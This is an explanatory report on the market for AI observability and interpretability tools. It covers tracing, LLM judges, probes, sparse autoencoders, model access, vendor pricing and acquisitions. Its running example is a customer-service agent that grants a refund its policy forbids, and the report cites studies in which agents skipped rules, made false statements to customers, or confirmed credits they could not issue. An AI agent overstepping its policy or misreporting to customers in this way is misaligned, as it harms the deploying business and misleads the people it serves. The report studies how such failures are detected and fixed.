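# Commercial demand for AI observability and interpretability tools

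## What the tools reveal and when it is worth paying for

Companies that build products on large language models need to know when those products fail. Most of the software they buy for this is an observability platform, which records and displays what a running application does so that its operators can find and fix failures. A smaller group of vendors sells analysis of a model's internals, meaning its weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. Their work draws on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Both kinds of vendor offer to explain why an AI system failed, but observability platforms look for the explanation in the application's recorded activity, while interpretability vendors look for it inside the model.

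The buyers also differ. Application developers build products on models, usually ones made by other companies, while model developers train models and control their weights. Either may want to understand a model's internals, or may be content with good logs and faster debugging. That depends on what each tool can reveal, who can use it, and what the buyer can do with the result. One small failure illustrates most of these differences.

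### A refund that policy forbids

A shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model connected to its order system. A customer asks for a refund on a $20 lamp. The shop takes returns for 30 days after delivery, and the lamp arrived 41 days ago. The customer is polite but persistent. The agent apologises, calls the refund tool and confirms that the money is on its way.

The shop is fictional, but its rule resembles those agents work under. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes an airline policy that bars compensation for a regular member who flies basic economy without travel insurance. If a flight is delayed, the agent may give eligible passengers a certificate worth $50 per passenger, but only after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the booking.

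Agents break such rules often, and sometimes while they appear to succeed. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) ran three models on airline and retail requests in an earlier version of that test, then examined the runs that the test had counted as successes. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of those runs contained a fault, such as a skipped rule or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5, one of the three models, did the grading, and the faults include milder ones such as an ignored preference, so the figures do not measure how often agents give money away. They do suggest that a shop that checks only whether requests were completed will miss many faults.

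### What a trace contains

A trace is the full record of one request to an AI application, from the user's input to the final output. It consists of spans. Each span covers one step, such as a model call, a document search or a tool call, with its inputs, outputs, time and cost. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that several platforms support, sets out a common format. In OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the guide to that format, every span carries the identifier of its trace and, apart from the first, the identifier of a parent span, so that software can rebuild the order and nesting of the steps. For the lamp, the trace might look like this:

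| Span | What it records | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | The customer's message, the final reply, start and end times | Unset |
| Order lookup | Order number in; delivery date (41 days ago) out | Unset |
| Policy search | Search words in; text of the 30-day rule out | Unset |
| Model call | Instructions and messages in; a request to call the refund tool out | Unset |
| Refund tool | Order number and $20 in; "completed" out | Unset |

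The last column shows no sign of a problem. "Unset" is the default status, and under the standard it means the operation finished without an error. "Error" is for events such as a server failure, so a forbidden refund that goes through counts as a completed operation. Imoh, in *Top 10 Best LLM Observability Tools in 2026*, describes the same situation from the operators' side, with users complaining of wrong answers and made-up citations while every service runs as it should.

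The text in the table may also be missing from a company's records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the part of the standard that covers model calls, recommends recording the settings, the token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and why the model stopped. The messages and system instructions are opt-in, and the standard warns that they may contain sensitive information. A company that leaves them off knows little more than that a model call took place and how long it was.

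With text recording switched on, the operators can read the text to find causes in the application, which the shop can repair without changing the model. The policy search might have returned an old page with a 60-day limit, or the order lookup might have returned the wrong date. Someone might also have slipped misleading text into the agent's input. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task with a false lead planted in a support ticket, where the customer writes that a staff member promised a full refund.

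None of them applies to the lamp. The model's input contained the correct date and the correct rule, and the next recorded event is the refund call. The trace doesn't show the operators why the model made that call.

### Scoring the agent

A trace covers only one customer, so to learn how often the agent breaks the returns rule, the shop needs an evaluation, which is a scored test of an application's outputs, run on a fixed dataset or on live traffic. Ordinary code can do some of the scoring, such as checking whether 41 days is more than 30. Where applying the policy requires judgement, many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs.

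The judge in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) receives the service policy, the conversation so far, the customer's current question and the agent's response. It is instructed to consider whether the agent needed a tool, chose the right one, gave it the right inputs and followed the policy, then to give a score from 1 to 5 with a short justification. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the policy, the task's correct outcome and the full transcript, and asked it to identify the turn where things went wrong. They also scored actions and statements separately. The lamp refund fails as an action, and the agent would also have failed on its statements if it had told the customer that returns stay open for 60 days.

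Evaluations can also help to find causes without anyone looking inside the model. Suppose the shop collects 200 conversations like the one about the lamp and reruns them with a single change: the software calculates the number of days since delivery and adds it to the agent's input. If most of the wrong refunds disappear, the shop has a fix and a fair idea of what was wrong.

### Looking inside the model

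The shop could ask the agent why it granted the refund. The agent would give a plausible answer, but that answer would be more output and may not match the computation that led to the refund. Interpretability in the strict sense excludes such self-reports and studies activations, the numbers a model computes in its intermediate layers while processing an input.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect one property. To build one for the lamp case, an engineer would gather a few thousand conversations, label each one "inside the returns window" or "outside" it, save the activations from just before the agent acts, and train the classifier to distinguish the two groups. The probe's result on the lamp conversation would suggest which repair to try. If the result is "outside", the activations contained the information that the deadline had passed, but the agent gave the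 refund anyway, perhaps because the customer kept asking. More training on how to refuse a persistent customer might then help. If the result is "inside", the agent probably miscounted the days early on, and the software should count them instead. Neither result is proof; for example, a probe can detect information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the decision.

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Goodfire, the best-known company in this trade, gives "conciseness" as an example. In one demonstration, it sorted financial texts by sentiment using three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business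 expansion". In the lamp example, the output would be a list of the features that were active just before the refund call. The list might include "apology", "customer at risk of leaving" and a feature related to exceptions to rules, which nobody at the shop had suspected.

Such a list gives the engineer leads to test, because people or other models label each feature after looking at the texts that activate it, and a label can be wrong. Engineers usually test a lead by steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. If the engineer turns down the "exceptions" feature and the wrong refunds stop while the legitimate ones continue, there is much stronger evidence that the feature was causing the wrong refunds.

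### Who can see what

All of this requires access to the activations, which most application developers do not have. Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where they send text and get back text and metadata. Even some of the text the model generates can be hidden from them. OpenAI's customer guide *Reasoning models* describes models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Customers pay for that reasoning and can see its length, but they cannot read it. They can request a summary, or an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. In a sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning.

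*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes three grades of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities of each word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models are often restricted to black-box access. According to the paper, developers are cautious because outsiders could leak or steal the weights, or work out a model's size from its word probabilities, and because supervising them takes staff time.

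The model developer decides which outside organisations get access that an ordinary customer, such as a shop with a refund problem, cannot get. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's raw reasoning, which is hidden from ordinary customers but is still only text. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

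Open-weight models are the alternative, because users can download the weights and then inspect and change the internals. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) counts the release of weights as full access. In practice, users also have to run the model on machines they control or find a hosting service that returns activations, because many hosts return only text.

Finding the cause of a model's behaviour sometimes requires its training data as well as its weights. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory, describes how Goodfire investigated why a round of training had made Ai2's Olmo 3 model more willing to comply with harmful requests as well as more capable. Goodfire traced part of the unwanted change to individual training examples in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not, and then tested targeted changes to the data. It could do so because Ai2 publishes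 the training examples, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes. Someone with only the finished model could not have found those examples, even by reading every activation.

### Four things a buyer may want

The word "understanding" covers at least four separate wants in this market, and the lamp gives a question for each.

| The buyer wants | Question about the lamp | Usual means | Access needed |
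|---|---|---|---|
| A record | What happened in this conversation? | Trace | Text and metadata |
| A quality score | How often does the agent break the returns rule? | Evaluation | Text and metadata |
| The cause in the application | Did a search, a tool or an instruction mislead the model? | Traces and repeated evaluations | Text and metadata |
| The cause inside the model | Why did the right rule and the right date still lead to a refund? | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering | Activations |

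A purchase shows demand for the cause inside the model only if the buyer pays for findings about the model's internals that cheaper methods could not have supplied. A company that buys a probe because it flags personal data at a lower price than an LLM judge is buying a quality score, even though the probe reads activations. Investment in an interpretability company doesn't count either, because the investor is betting on later sales. And a buyer who wants to know why an agent failed may be satisfied to learn that the search returned an old policy page, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

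A clear case of demand for interpretability would be a model developer paying someone to find the mechanism behind a problem after its logs and behavioural tests had failed to explain it. One recent episode resembles this. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to find causes inside the model, but a company may also hold acquisition talks to hire a team or keep it from a rival.

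### When a diagnosis pays

A diagnosis is worth buying when

*p* × *G* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the finding changes the fix, *G* is the gain from the better fix over the one that the company would have made anyway, and *C* is the cost of the diagnosis. If the company would do the same thing whatever the answer, *p* is zero and the finding has no commercial value, however interesting it may be.

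The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Each of these 1,000 failures loses the shop $20, for a total of $20,000 a month. Traces and evaluations locate the causes of $14,000 of this loss: stale policy pages, a lookup that returns the wrong date, and a loosely worded instruction. The remaining $6,000 comes from cases like the lamp, in which the model had all the information it needed. Any finding about the model's internals could therefore be worth at most $6,000 a month to this shop.

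How much of it the shop could recover with such a finding depends on what the shop can change. Suppose that without a finding, the shop would reword the instructions and hope that helps.

| | Closed-model user | Open-weight user |
|---|---|---|
| Possible responses to a finding | Change the instructions or the input, switch models | The same, and also retrain the model, steer it, or run a probe on live traffic |
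| Chance that the finding changes the fix | 10% | 40% |
| Extra saving if it does | $2,000 a month | $3,000 a month |
| Value of the finding | $200 a month | $1,200 a month |
| Value over a year | $2,400 | $14,400 |

If the diagnosis costs $10,000, the open-weight user is $4,400 ahead after a year and the closed-model user loses $7,600. The closed-model user would also have to get the finding from the model's developer or from a researcher who had found the same fault in an open-weight model. Some closed-model services let customers retrain a model through the developer, which would reduce the difference.

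The result depends on traffic volume. A shop with ten times the traffic and the same diagnosis cost would find the work worthwhile on either kind of model, at $24,000 or $144,000 a year. A model developer has even more to gain, because it can retrain the model and one repair reaches every customer. If 500 customers each lose $6,000 a month to the same fault, they lose $3 million a month in total, although the fault affects the developer only through complaints and cancelled contracts. By this reasoning, the natural buyers of findings about model internals are model developers, followed by large users of open-weight models. Goodfire does aim its current product at teams that train or fine-tune models.

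The result depends just as much on the fallback. Instead of rewording instructions, the shop could put a few lines of code in front of the refund tool to reject refunds for orders delivered more than 30 days ago. If that stops $5,000 of the remaining $6,000 a month, only $1,000 a month is left to gain. Even if a better fix recovered all of it, the finding would be worth 40% of that to the open-weight user, which is $400 a month or $4,800 a year. This no longer covers the finding's cost, even though the shop still would not know why the model grants the refunds.

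Such checks work in tests. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) put a rule checker between agents and their tools. In 1,368 retail trials, the checker refused 153 tool calls, spread over 131 trials, and 24 of those refusals concerned where a refund should go. The agent still completed its task in 108 of the 131 trials. The method works only for rules that someone can write down, and it does not cover what the agent tells the customer. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent has no tool for issuing a credit and fails by confirming one to the customer, so a check on tool calls would have nothing to refuse.

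The rule also works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody has good numbers for them. A bank that fears a single $10 million error has to guess both *p* and *G*, and if fear inflates its guesses, the rule can justify almost any price.

### Why demand might be weak

If spending on findings about model internals turns out to be small, there are at least five possible explanations. Each has different implications for sellers and would be supported by different evidence.

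Buyers may want failures to stop without caring what inside the model causes them. The best evidence would come from companies that already run open-weight models, have engineers who could use the tools, and could get them cheaply or free. If those companies don't use the tools, and don't mention causes inside the model when researchers ask what they lack, they most likely don't care about those causes.

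If lack of access is what limits spending, users of open-weight models and model developers should buy far more than similar companies on closed models, and a company that switches to open weights should start buying soon afterwards. Some application developers are now switching to cut costs, which provides a rough test. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the gross margin of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% because of model costs, and turned positive after it built a model on the open-weight Kimi K3. Harvey and similar companies can now, in principle, read activations. However, a company that switches to save money may be slow to spend the savings on research.

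The lamp calculation already makes the case for cheaper substitutes. In this case, buyers care and have access to model internals, but a coded rule, an LLM judge or a rerun with one change gives them most of what they need. Evidence for this would be a company that tries methods based on internals, compares them with the alternatives and chooses the alternatives. Some demand should survive where the substitutes are weak or expensive, for instance where a company must screen too many messages to afford an LLM judge on each one, though even then it may just be buying a cheaper way to score them.

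If immature methods are what limits purchases, many customers would have abandoned pilots. They would report that the features had misleading labels, that steering broke something else, or that the work took months of a specialist's time. Purchases should rise as the methods improve, even if access and price stay the same. While the methods are immature, model developers would pay for research but still base their release decisions on behavioural tests. This explanation is easy to confuse with the one about substitutes, because in both cases the customer gives up the tool after a trial. Controlled comparisons can partly separate the two by showing whether a method fails by its own standard, and so is immature, or works but loses to a cheaper substitute.

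The remaining possibility is that buyers cannot check what they are sold. A shop told that an "exceptions to rules" feature caused its refunds cannot easily tell whether the explanation is true or merely plausible, so a careful buyer will pay little for even a correct explanation. If this is holding the market back, customers should prefer products with a measurable error rate to written explanations, and sales should follow independent tests or contracts that tie payment to results. Sellers can also make a finding checkable by turning it into a prediction. In the Olmo work that Ai2 describes, Goodfire predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run. Its customers could likewise ask for a forecast of which refunds will stop after the fix and compare it with the next month's traces.

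## What observability platforms record and how they charge

The shop in the lamp example could buy tracing and evaluation tools from several vendors. LangSmith comes from LangChain, which also makes software for building agents. Langfuse is an open-source platform now owned by the database company ClickHouse. Braintrust is a start-up focused on evaluation. Datadog, an older company that monitors servers, databases and websites, has added monitoring for language models. Arize and Weights & Biases, which makes Weave, started with tools for conventional machine learning. All six record much the same things and differ more in what they do with the records and what they charge for.

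### From code to trace

Before a platform can show anything, engineers have to instrument the application, which means adding code that reports each step as it runs. For common cases this takes minutes. With Datadog's *Agent Observability*, an engineer installs a Python package, fills in a few settings and puts one word in front of the command that starts the program. The package then records calls to the main model providers. Steps it does not recognise, such as the shop's own order lookup, need a marker in the code. Each marked step opens a span when it starts and closes it when it finishes. The spans then go to the platform in batches, which for LangChain contain up to 100 spans each.

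Some companies instead route their model calls through a gateway, a relay that logs whatever passes through it. This takes almost no code, but a gateway records only what is sent to and from the model. A fault inside the order system would appear in its logs only if the result later went to the model.

For the names of spans and fields, many platforms follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. OpenTelemetry recommends naming a model-call span after the operation and the model, as in "chat shop-model". A call to a model on another service normally gets the label "client", and a call to a model running in the same process can get the label "internal". Field names share a prefix, as in gen_ai.request.model and gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, which OpenObserve, another vendor, points out makes them easy to filter as a group. Here is a fuller trace of the lamp refund, including the second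 model call, which writes the confirmation to the customer:

| Span | Parent | Time | Tokens in / out | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent returns-agent | none | 6.0 s | | Conversation number |
| execute_tool order_lookup | invoke_agent | 0.2 s | | Order number, delivery date |
| execute_tool policy_search | invoke_agent | 0.4 s | | Search words, text found |
| chat shop-model | invoke_agent | 2.3 s | 2,400 / 40 | Stopped to call a tool |
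| execute_tool refund | invoke_agent | 0.9 s | | Order number, $20 |
| chat shop-model | invoke_agent | 2.1 s | 2,500 / 60 | Stopped because the reply was complete |

Platforms add some fields of their own. Datadog, for instance, estimates the cost of each request from its token counts and the provider's public prices.

The conventions are not settled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "development", and under its rules existing instrumentation should keep the older version unless the user opts in to the new one. OpenObserve considers the fields for simple chat stable enough for production use, but says those for agents are still changing. Still, a shared format makes it easier to change vendors. Langfuse tells LangSmith customers that they can redirect their spans and see the first traces the same day, or run both platforms side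 by side. If switching is that easy, no vendor can charge much more than its rivals for recording alone, which may be one reason they all sell evaluation and diagnosis as well.

### Storage, sampling and replay

Traces are bulky because each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far. In the lamp trace, the second call resends nearly everything in the first. Companies can save money by keeping fewer traces or by keeping most of them only briefly. LangChain suggests rules that keep 10% of all traces for longer, or every trace that contains an error. The error rule would miss the lamp refund, since none of its spans has an error status. A random 10% sample is enough to find common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects 20 customers a month, there is about a 12% chance that the sample contains none of them (0.9 to the power of 20).

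An engineer looking for wrong refunds can search the text of the stored traces or filter them by tool, date, cost or score. After finding the lamp trace, the engineer can load its messages into a playground, a page for running the same input with other instructions or another model. This reruns the input but doesn't reproduce the original computation. Models often answer the same input differently, so the engineer might need 20 runs to learn whether the agent grants this refund always, usually or rarely.

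### Evaluations and the judge's own errors

Failures found in live traffic can become offline tests, which run on a fixed dataset before each release. Once someone spots the lamp refund, an engineer saves the conversation, the order data and the correct outcome (no refund) as a test case, and every later version of the agent has to pass it. Langfuse can make a release depend on the test results. Test cases also outlast the traces they came from. LangChain keeps datasets indefinitely, and Datadog keeps them for three years.

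When an LLM judge does the scoring, someone has to check its accuracy. The platforms provide annotation queues for this, which are lists of traces for staff to read and label. Suppose staff at the shop label 400 conversations, chosen to include many doubtful refunds, and find that the agent broke the returns rule in 40 of them. The judge catches 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags 18 of the other 360. It agrees with the staff 93.5% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree 90% of the time, so the hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (5%) are more useful.

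If 1% of live conversations break the rule, this judge flags 0.8% of traffic correctly and 4.95% wrongly, so only about one flag in seven is real. The shop can still estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With 5.75% of traffic flagged, the result is 0.75 / 75, or 1%. But a sample of 360 labelled conversations is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 4%, which would put the true rate at 2.3%. Without calibration, a judge's scores can help staff decide which traces to read first, but they are a poor measure of how often the agent fails.

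Alerts notify staff when a number crosses a threshold. Langfuse says its alerts can cover the number of steps, average cost, response time or an evaluation score. LangSmith's alerts cover run counts, errors, response time, cost and feedback scores over windows of 5 or 15 minutes. To catch the lamp problem, the shop would need an alert on a score, because a forbidden refund would not trigger any of the others.

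### What the platforms record, and what they leave out

The next table compares four of the platforms as of late November and early December 2026. It uses LangChain's *Pricing*, Langfuse's *Pricing*, Braintrust's *Predictable pricing. Designed to scale* and Datadog's product pages. Arize and Weave also store nested steps with their inputs, outputs, timings and scores.

| Platform | Records | Tools for grouping or diagnosing failures | Main billing units | Access to traces |
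|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith (LangChain) | Steps, feedback, scores | Engine | Traces, seats | 14 or 180 days |
| Langfuse | Steps, chat sessions, user feedback, scores | Halo, an AI assistant | Traces, steps and scores, all at one rate | 30 days, 90 days or 3 years |
| Braintrust | Logs, experiments, scores | Patterns | Gigabytes, scores | 14 or 30 days; up to 180 for a fee |
| Datadog | Steps, linked to data on servers, databases and user sessions | Patterns, Insights | Model calls | 15 days; up to 90 for a fee |

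The price lists and product overviews of these four vendors include no feature that reads activations. The vendors could hardly offer one to customers of closed models.

Customers of LangSmith and Datadog see a record of steps and text, though some of the marketing could give a different impression. AWS's *LangSmith Agent Engineering Platform (Self-Hosted)*, a listing in Amazon's software marketplace, advertises a view of "exactly how your agent thinks and acts". In a testimonial for Datadog, the security company Twine praises "complete visibility into our agents' reasoning". A platform can also display a model's written reasoning if the provider releases it, but like any self-report, that reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer. If the lamp agent had written "this order is still within the returns window", the shop would have a useful lead, but it still wouldn't know whether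 the model had miscounted the days or had chosen the refund first and then produced a justification for it.

### What 500,000 requests cost

Each platform's billing unit determines which habits are expensive. LangSmith counts an agent run of up to 25,000 steps as one trace, so its pricing suits long runs. It also charges $39 a month for each person with an account, which discourages companies from adding the customer-service staff who could best label traces. Langfuse counts each trace, step and score as one unit, so more detailed recording costs more. Braintrust charges by the gigabyte, which makes long conversations expensive, and charges separately for scores. Datadog bills only for model calls and records the other steps at no extra charge.

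For example, a shop might handle 500,000 requests a month, each with the same six spans and 5,000 tokens as the lamp trace. An LLM judge scores 10% of the requests.

On Langfuse's Pro plan, each request uses seven units, one for the trace and six for the spans, so 500,000 requests a month use 3.5 million units. According to Langfuse's *Billable Units*, records created by its built-in judge also count. If each judgement adds a trace, a step and a score, the judge uses another 150,000 units. The plan costs $199 a month and includes 100,000 units. The next 900,000 units cost $8 per 100,000, and units beyond the first million, up to 10 million, cost $7 per 100,000.

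Braintrust's Pro plan costs $249 a month and includes 5 GB of data and 50,000 scores. Its calculator equates 65 million tokens with 0.73 GB, so the shop's 2.5 billion tokens come to about 28 GB. The 23 GB above the allowance cost $3 per GB. The shop's scores just fit within the allowance, and extra ones would cost $1.50 per 1,000.

| Monthly cost | Langfuse Pro | Braintrust Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $199 | $249 |
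| Recording 500,000 requests | $247 | $69 |
| Scores for 10% of requests | $11 | $0 |
| Total | $457 | $318 |
| Total if the judge scores every request | $551 | $993 |

Braintrust is cheaper until the judge scores a little under a third of requests, after which Langfuse is cheaper. Longer conversations can also make Langfuse cheaper. With ten times as much text per request and 10% of requests scored, Braintrust's bill rises to about $1,076 while Langfuse's stays at $457. Langfuse Pro gives access to three years of traces, and Braintrust Pro to 30 days. Extending Braintrust's retention to 90 days would add about $28 a month at the original text length. The same traffic makes a million model calls on Datadog, where 90-day retention alone would add $900 a month at the rates in Datadog's *Pricing*.

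Neither total includes the cost of the judge model. If the judge reads 5,000 tokens per conversation at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each judgement costs half a cent, or $250 a month for 10% of the traffic and $2,500 for all of it. LangChain sells a ready-made judge that looks for perceived errors at $0.015 per evaluation, which would raise those monthly costs to $750 and $7,500. A company that wants a score for every conversation can therefore pay several times as much for judging as for recording. Probes and other cheaper scorers would compete against these judging prices.

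Vendors' own price comparisons depend heavily on their assumptions. Langfuse estimates that 500,000 traces a month cost $621 on its Pro plan and $3,895 on LangSmith. This assumes five users, ten spans and one score per trace, and a paid upgrade to longer retention for every trace, which LangSmith customers can decline. With 100 spans per trace and no upgrade, the same rates give about $3,561 for Langfuse and $2,645 for LangSmith. The LangSmith totals use Langfuse's figure of $5 per 1,000 traces, whereas *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026) gave $2.50. Langfuse also warns that from December 2026 LangSmith's maker, LangChain, may train on traces from self-serve plans unless the customer opts out, but LangChain's price page states that it does not train models on customers' data.

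### Free and self-hosted versions

All four vendors have a free hosted plan. The monthly allowance is 5,000 traces on LangSmith, 50,000 units on Langfuse, 1 GB and 10,000 scores on Braintrust, and 40,000 model calls on Datadog. Langfuse also lets anyone run its platform on their own servers under the permissive MIT licence, with tracing, evaluations and annotation included and no limit on use. Self-hosting can cost far more with other vendors. AWS lists self-hosted LangSmith at $150,000 a year for the licence plus at least $150,000 a year in usage. Braintrust's enterprise licence is listed on AWS at $250,000 for 12 months, although large buyers can negotiate.

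Free distribution makes it hard to infer demand from user counts. Langfuse reports that 21 of the 50 largest US companies use its platform. It also reports that the drug company Merck hosts the platform on its own servers and runs about 80 AI applications on it, with more than 200 people building them. Companies that use a tool this heavily must find it useful. But these counts can include users who pay Langfuse nothing, and they don't show how many would stay if the free version disappeared.

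Moves from self-hosting to the hosted service are better evidence of commercial demand. Langfuse names two companies that made the move, the design company Canva and the payments company SumUp. Given their size, they presumably pay for it. But they may be paying to avoid running a database, since the software is much the same in both versions. Downloads of free interpretability tools need the same caution, because they also show interest but not willingness to pay.

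### More than logging

Evaluations and failure clustering produce knowledge that nobody could get by reading trace logs one at a time. Datadog's Patterns tool sorts conversations into topics, and its Insights tool looks for recurring problems and reports a root cause, the evidence and a recommended fix for each. LangSmith's Engine groups failures into issues, diagnoses faults in the code, proposes changes to code and instructions, and writes new evaluations to catch repeats. Braintrust's tool, also called Patterns, finds recurring issues and suggests fixes.

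Such a tool might show the shop that most wrong refunds go to customers who ask at least three times and whose orders arrived 31 to 45 days ago. The shop could then rerun those conversations without the repeated requests and compare the results with unedited reruns to see whether persistence is one of the causes.

LangChain charges about $7 to $45 for each Engine run. Engine runs every six hours, so a customer who keeps that schedule pays about $840 to $5,400 in a 30-day month. Even the lower figure is more than either platform's total for recording the shop's traffic and scoring 10% of it. LangChain evidently expects some buyers to want more than a record of their traffic, though list prices don't show how many customers pay them.

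These tools find causes in the application, or in the relation between its inputs and outputs. Datadog's example of an insight is a recurring error in a tool call. When the model had everything it needed and still failed, the tools can describe the circumstances in detail without identifying the mechanism.

Not knowing the mechanism matters most for inputs that nobody has tried. If the repaired agent gets through 1,000 test conversations with no wrong refund, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar conversations is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 1,500 failures in 500,000 monthly requests. The test gives the shop little assurance about next month's promotion, which has a different returns rule, or about a customer who pleads in a way the dataset lacks. The shop also can't easily tell whether the wrong refunds and some other fault, such as waiving delivery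 fees for customers who complain, come from one learned tendency or two. A correct account of the mechanism might show how the agent would handle new inputs and whether the two faults share a cause. The second question matters more to the model's developer, who could repair both faults at once if they did.

The price lists include no features for reading activations, but this is weak evidence about what buyers want, since closed models rule such features out. Datadog's case is slightly more informative because the company also monitors vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, and the graphics processors that run them. Some of its customers therefore have activations on machines Datadog already monitors, but it offers them help with slow, overheating or idle hardware rather than with reading those activations. Datadog may have found no demand for activation-reading tools, or it may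 consider the methods too immature to sell.

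## What investors and acquirers paid for observability companies

Most observability vendors don't publish their revenue. Their deals give an indirect measure of demand, because investors and acquirers normally see a company's accounts before they commit. Of the six vendors in the price and feature comparisons, all except Datadog were sold or raised money between March 2025 and November 2026.

| Company | Announced | Buyer or lead investor | Price or valuation |
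|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases | March 2025 | CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI | Reportedly $1.7 billion |
| Langfuse | January 2026 | ClickHouse, a database company | Undisclosed |
| Braintrust | February 2026 | ICONIQ, an investment firm | $80 million raised, at a reported valuation of $800 million |
| Arize | August 2026 | Dynatrace, a monitoring company | $915 million |
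| LangChain | November 2026 | CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Alphabet | $300 million raised at a valuation of $3 billion |

The prices cover more than observability. CoreWeave's customers train models on its machines, so Weights & Biases' older software for tracking training may well have mattered more to CoreWeave than Weave did. A report describes a Langfuse Series B round in March 2026, but ClickHouse already owned Langfuse by then.

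### Arize's price and its revenue

Dynatrace (2026) announced on 13 August that it would buy Arize for cash and stock. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported on 2 October that the purchase had closed. According to NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize*, Arize disclosed neither its customer count nor its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions.

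Dynatrace did give investors a figure from which outsiders can estimate that revenue. It expects Arize to add about 200 basis points, or two percentage points, to its ARR growth in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. That growth starts from the $2,054 million of ARR that Dynatrace reported for March 2026, so:

Arize's contribution ≈ 2% × $2,054 million ≈ $41 million

price / contribution ≈ $915 million / $41 million ≈ 22

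If Dynatrace rounded to the nearest half or quarter of a percentage point, the true ratio could be a few points higher or lower. Timing adds more uncertainty, because the $41 million is a forecast for March 2027, more than seven months after the announcement, and Arize was presumably growing. If its revenue was doubling every year, its ARR in August 2026 was about $27 million, and Dynatrace paid about 34 times that. The forecast may also include sales that Arize could not have made without Dynatrace's help.

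Arize seems to be losing money. Dynatrace expects the purchase to lower its operating margin for the year by 1.75 percentage points, excluding share-based pay and some other costs. At the March quarter's rate, Dynatrace's revenue is about $2.1 billion a year, so the purchase would reduce operating profit by roughly $30 million to $40 million. Arize can bring in at most about $20 million between October and March, which implies costs of around $50 million over those six months. Some of those costs may be Dynatrace's own spending on combining the products, but either way it paid for expected growth rather than current profits.

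Part of the price is for the staff. About $815 million is cash, and most of the rest is share awards that replace those held by Arize employees who join Dynatrace. Both founders are moving too, and one, Jason Lopatecki, will continue to run the team. Without the share awards, the ratio of the price to the March 2027 forecast drops to about 20.

Dynatrace's stated reasons are about the application. AI engineers test their agents with one set of tools, while other staff monitor the underlying servers and software with another. When an answer is poor or a transaction fails, Dynatrace says, "the cause can sit anywhere from the prompt to the infrastructure". Lopatecki says he and his co-founder started Arize because AI teams needed to know that their agents were working correctly, not just running. In the lamp example, Arize started by selling the quality score, and Dynatrace wants to sell a way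 to find the cause in the application. The announcement mentions the graphics processors that run models, but only how heavily they are used.

At least one customer sees the purchase the same way. Mark Tomlinson, who works on performance and observability at the payments company FreedomPay, told TechTarget that companies will have millions of home-made agents, most of them untested. He welcomed Arize as an addition to Dynatrace's "find and fix" work. He did not mention the inner workings of the models in those agents, but his comment was short and may not cover everything he wants.

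### LangChain's $3 billion

LangChain's valuation is more than three times Arize's price, but less information is available about LangChain's revenue. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, reports that the company has raised $460 million in total and that more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith. Goldman (2025), in *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*, covered the round a year earlier, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. LangChain gave Goldman no financial figures, but said that a published estimate of $12 million to $16 million in ARR was "low for where we are today". At the top of that range, the 2025 investors paid about 78 times ARR. If LangChain's comment was accurate, the real multiple was lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

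Dynatrace paid 22 times Arize's expected revenue. LangChain would need about $135 million in ARR for its new valuation to be the same multiple of revenue. That could come from 7,000 organisations paying an average of about $19,000 a year. They would have to be considerably larger customers than the example shop, which would pay Langfuse about $5,500 a year for its 500,000 requests a month. The revenue could also come from 450 large companies paying $300,000 a year, the AWS list price for self-hosted LangSmith. Neither is absurd for a supplier to Toyota, Nvidia and Salesforce, but the 7,000 organisations may include users of LangSmith's free plan.

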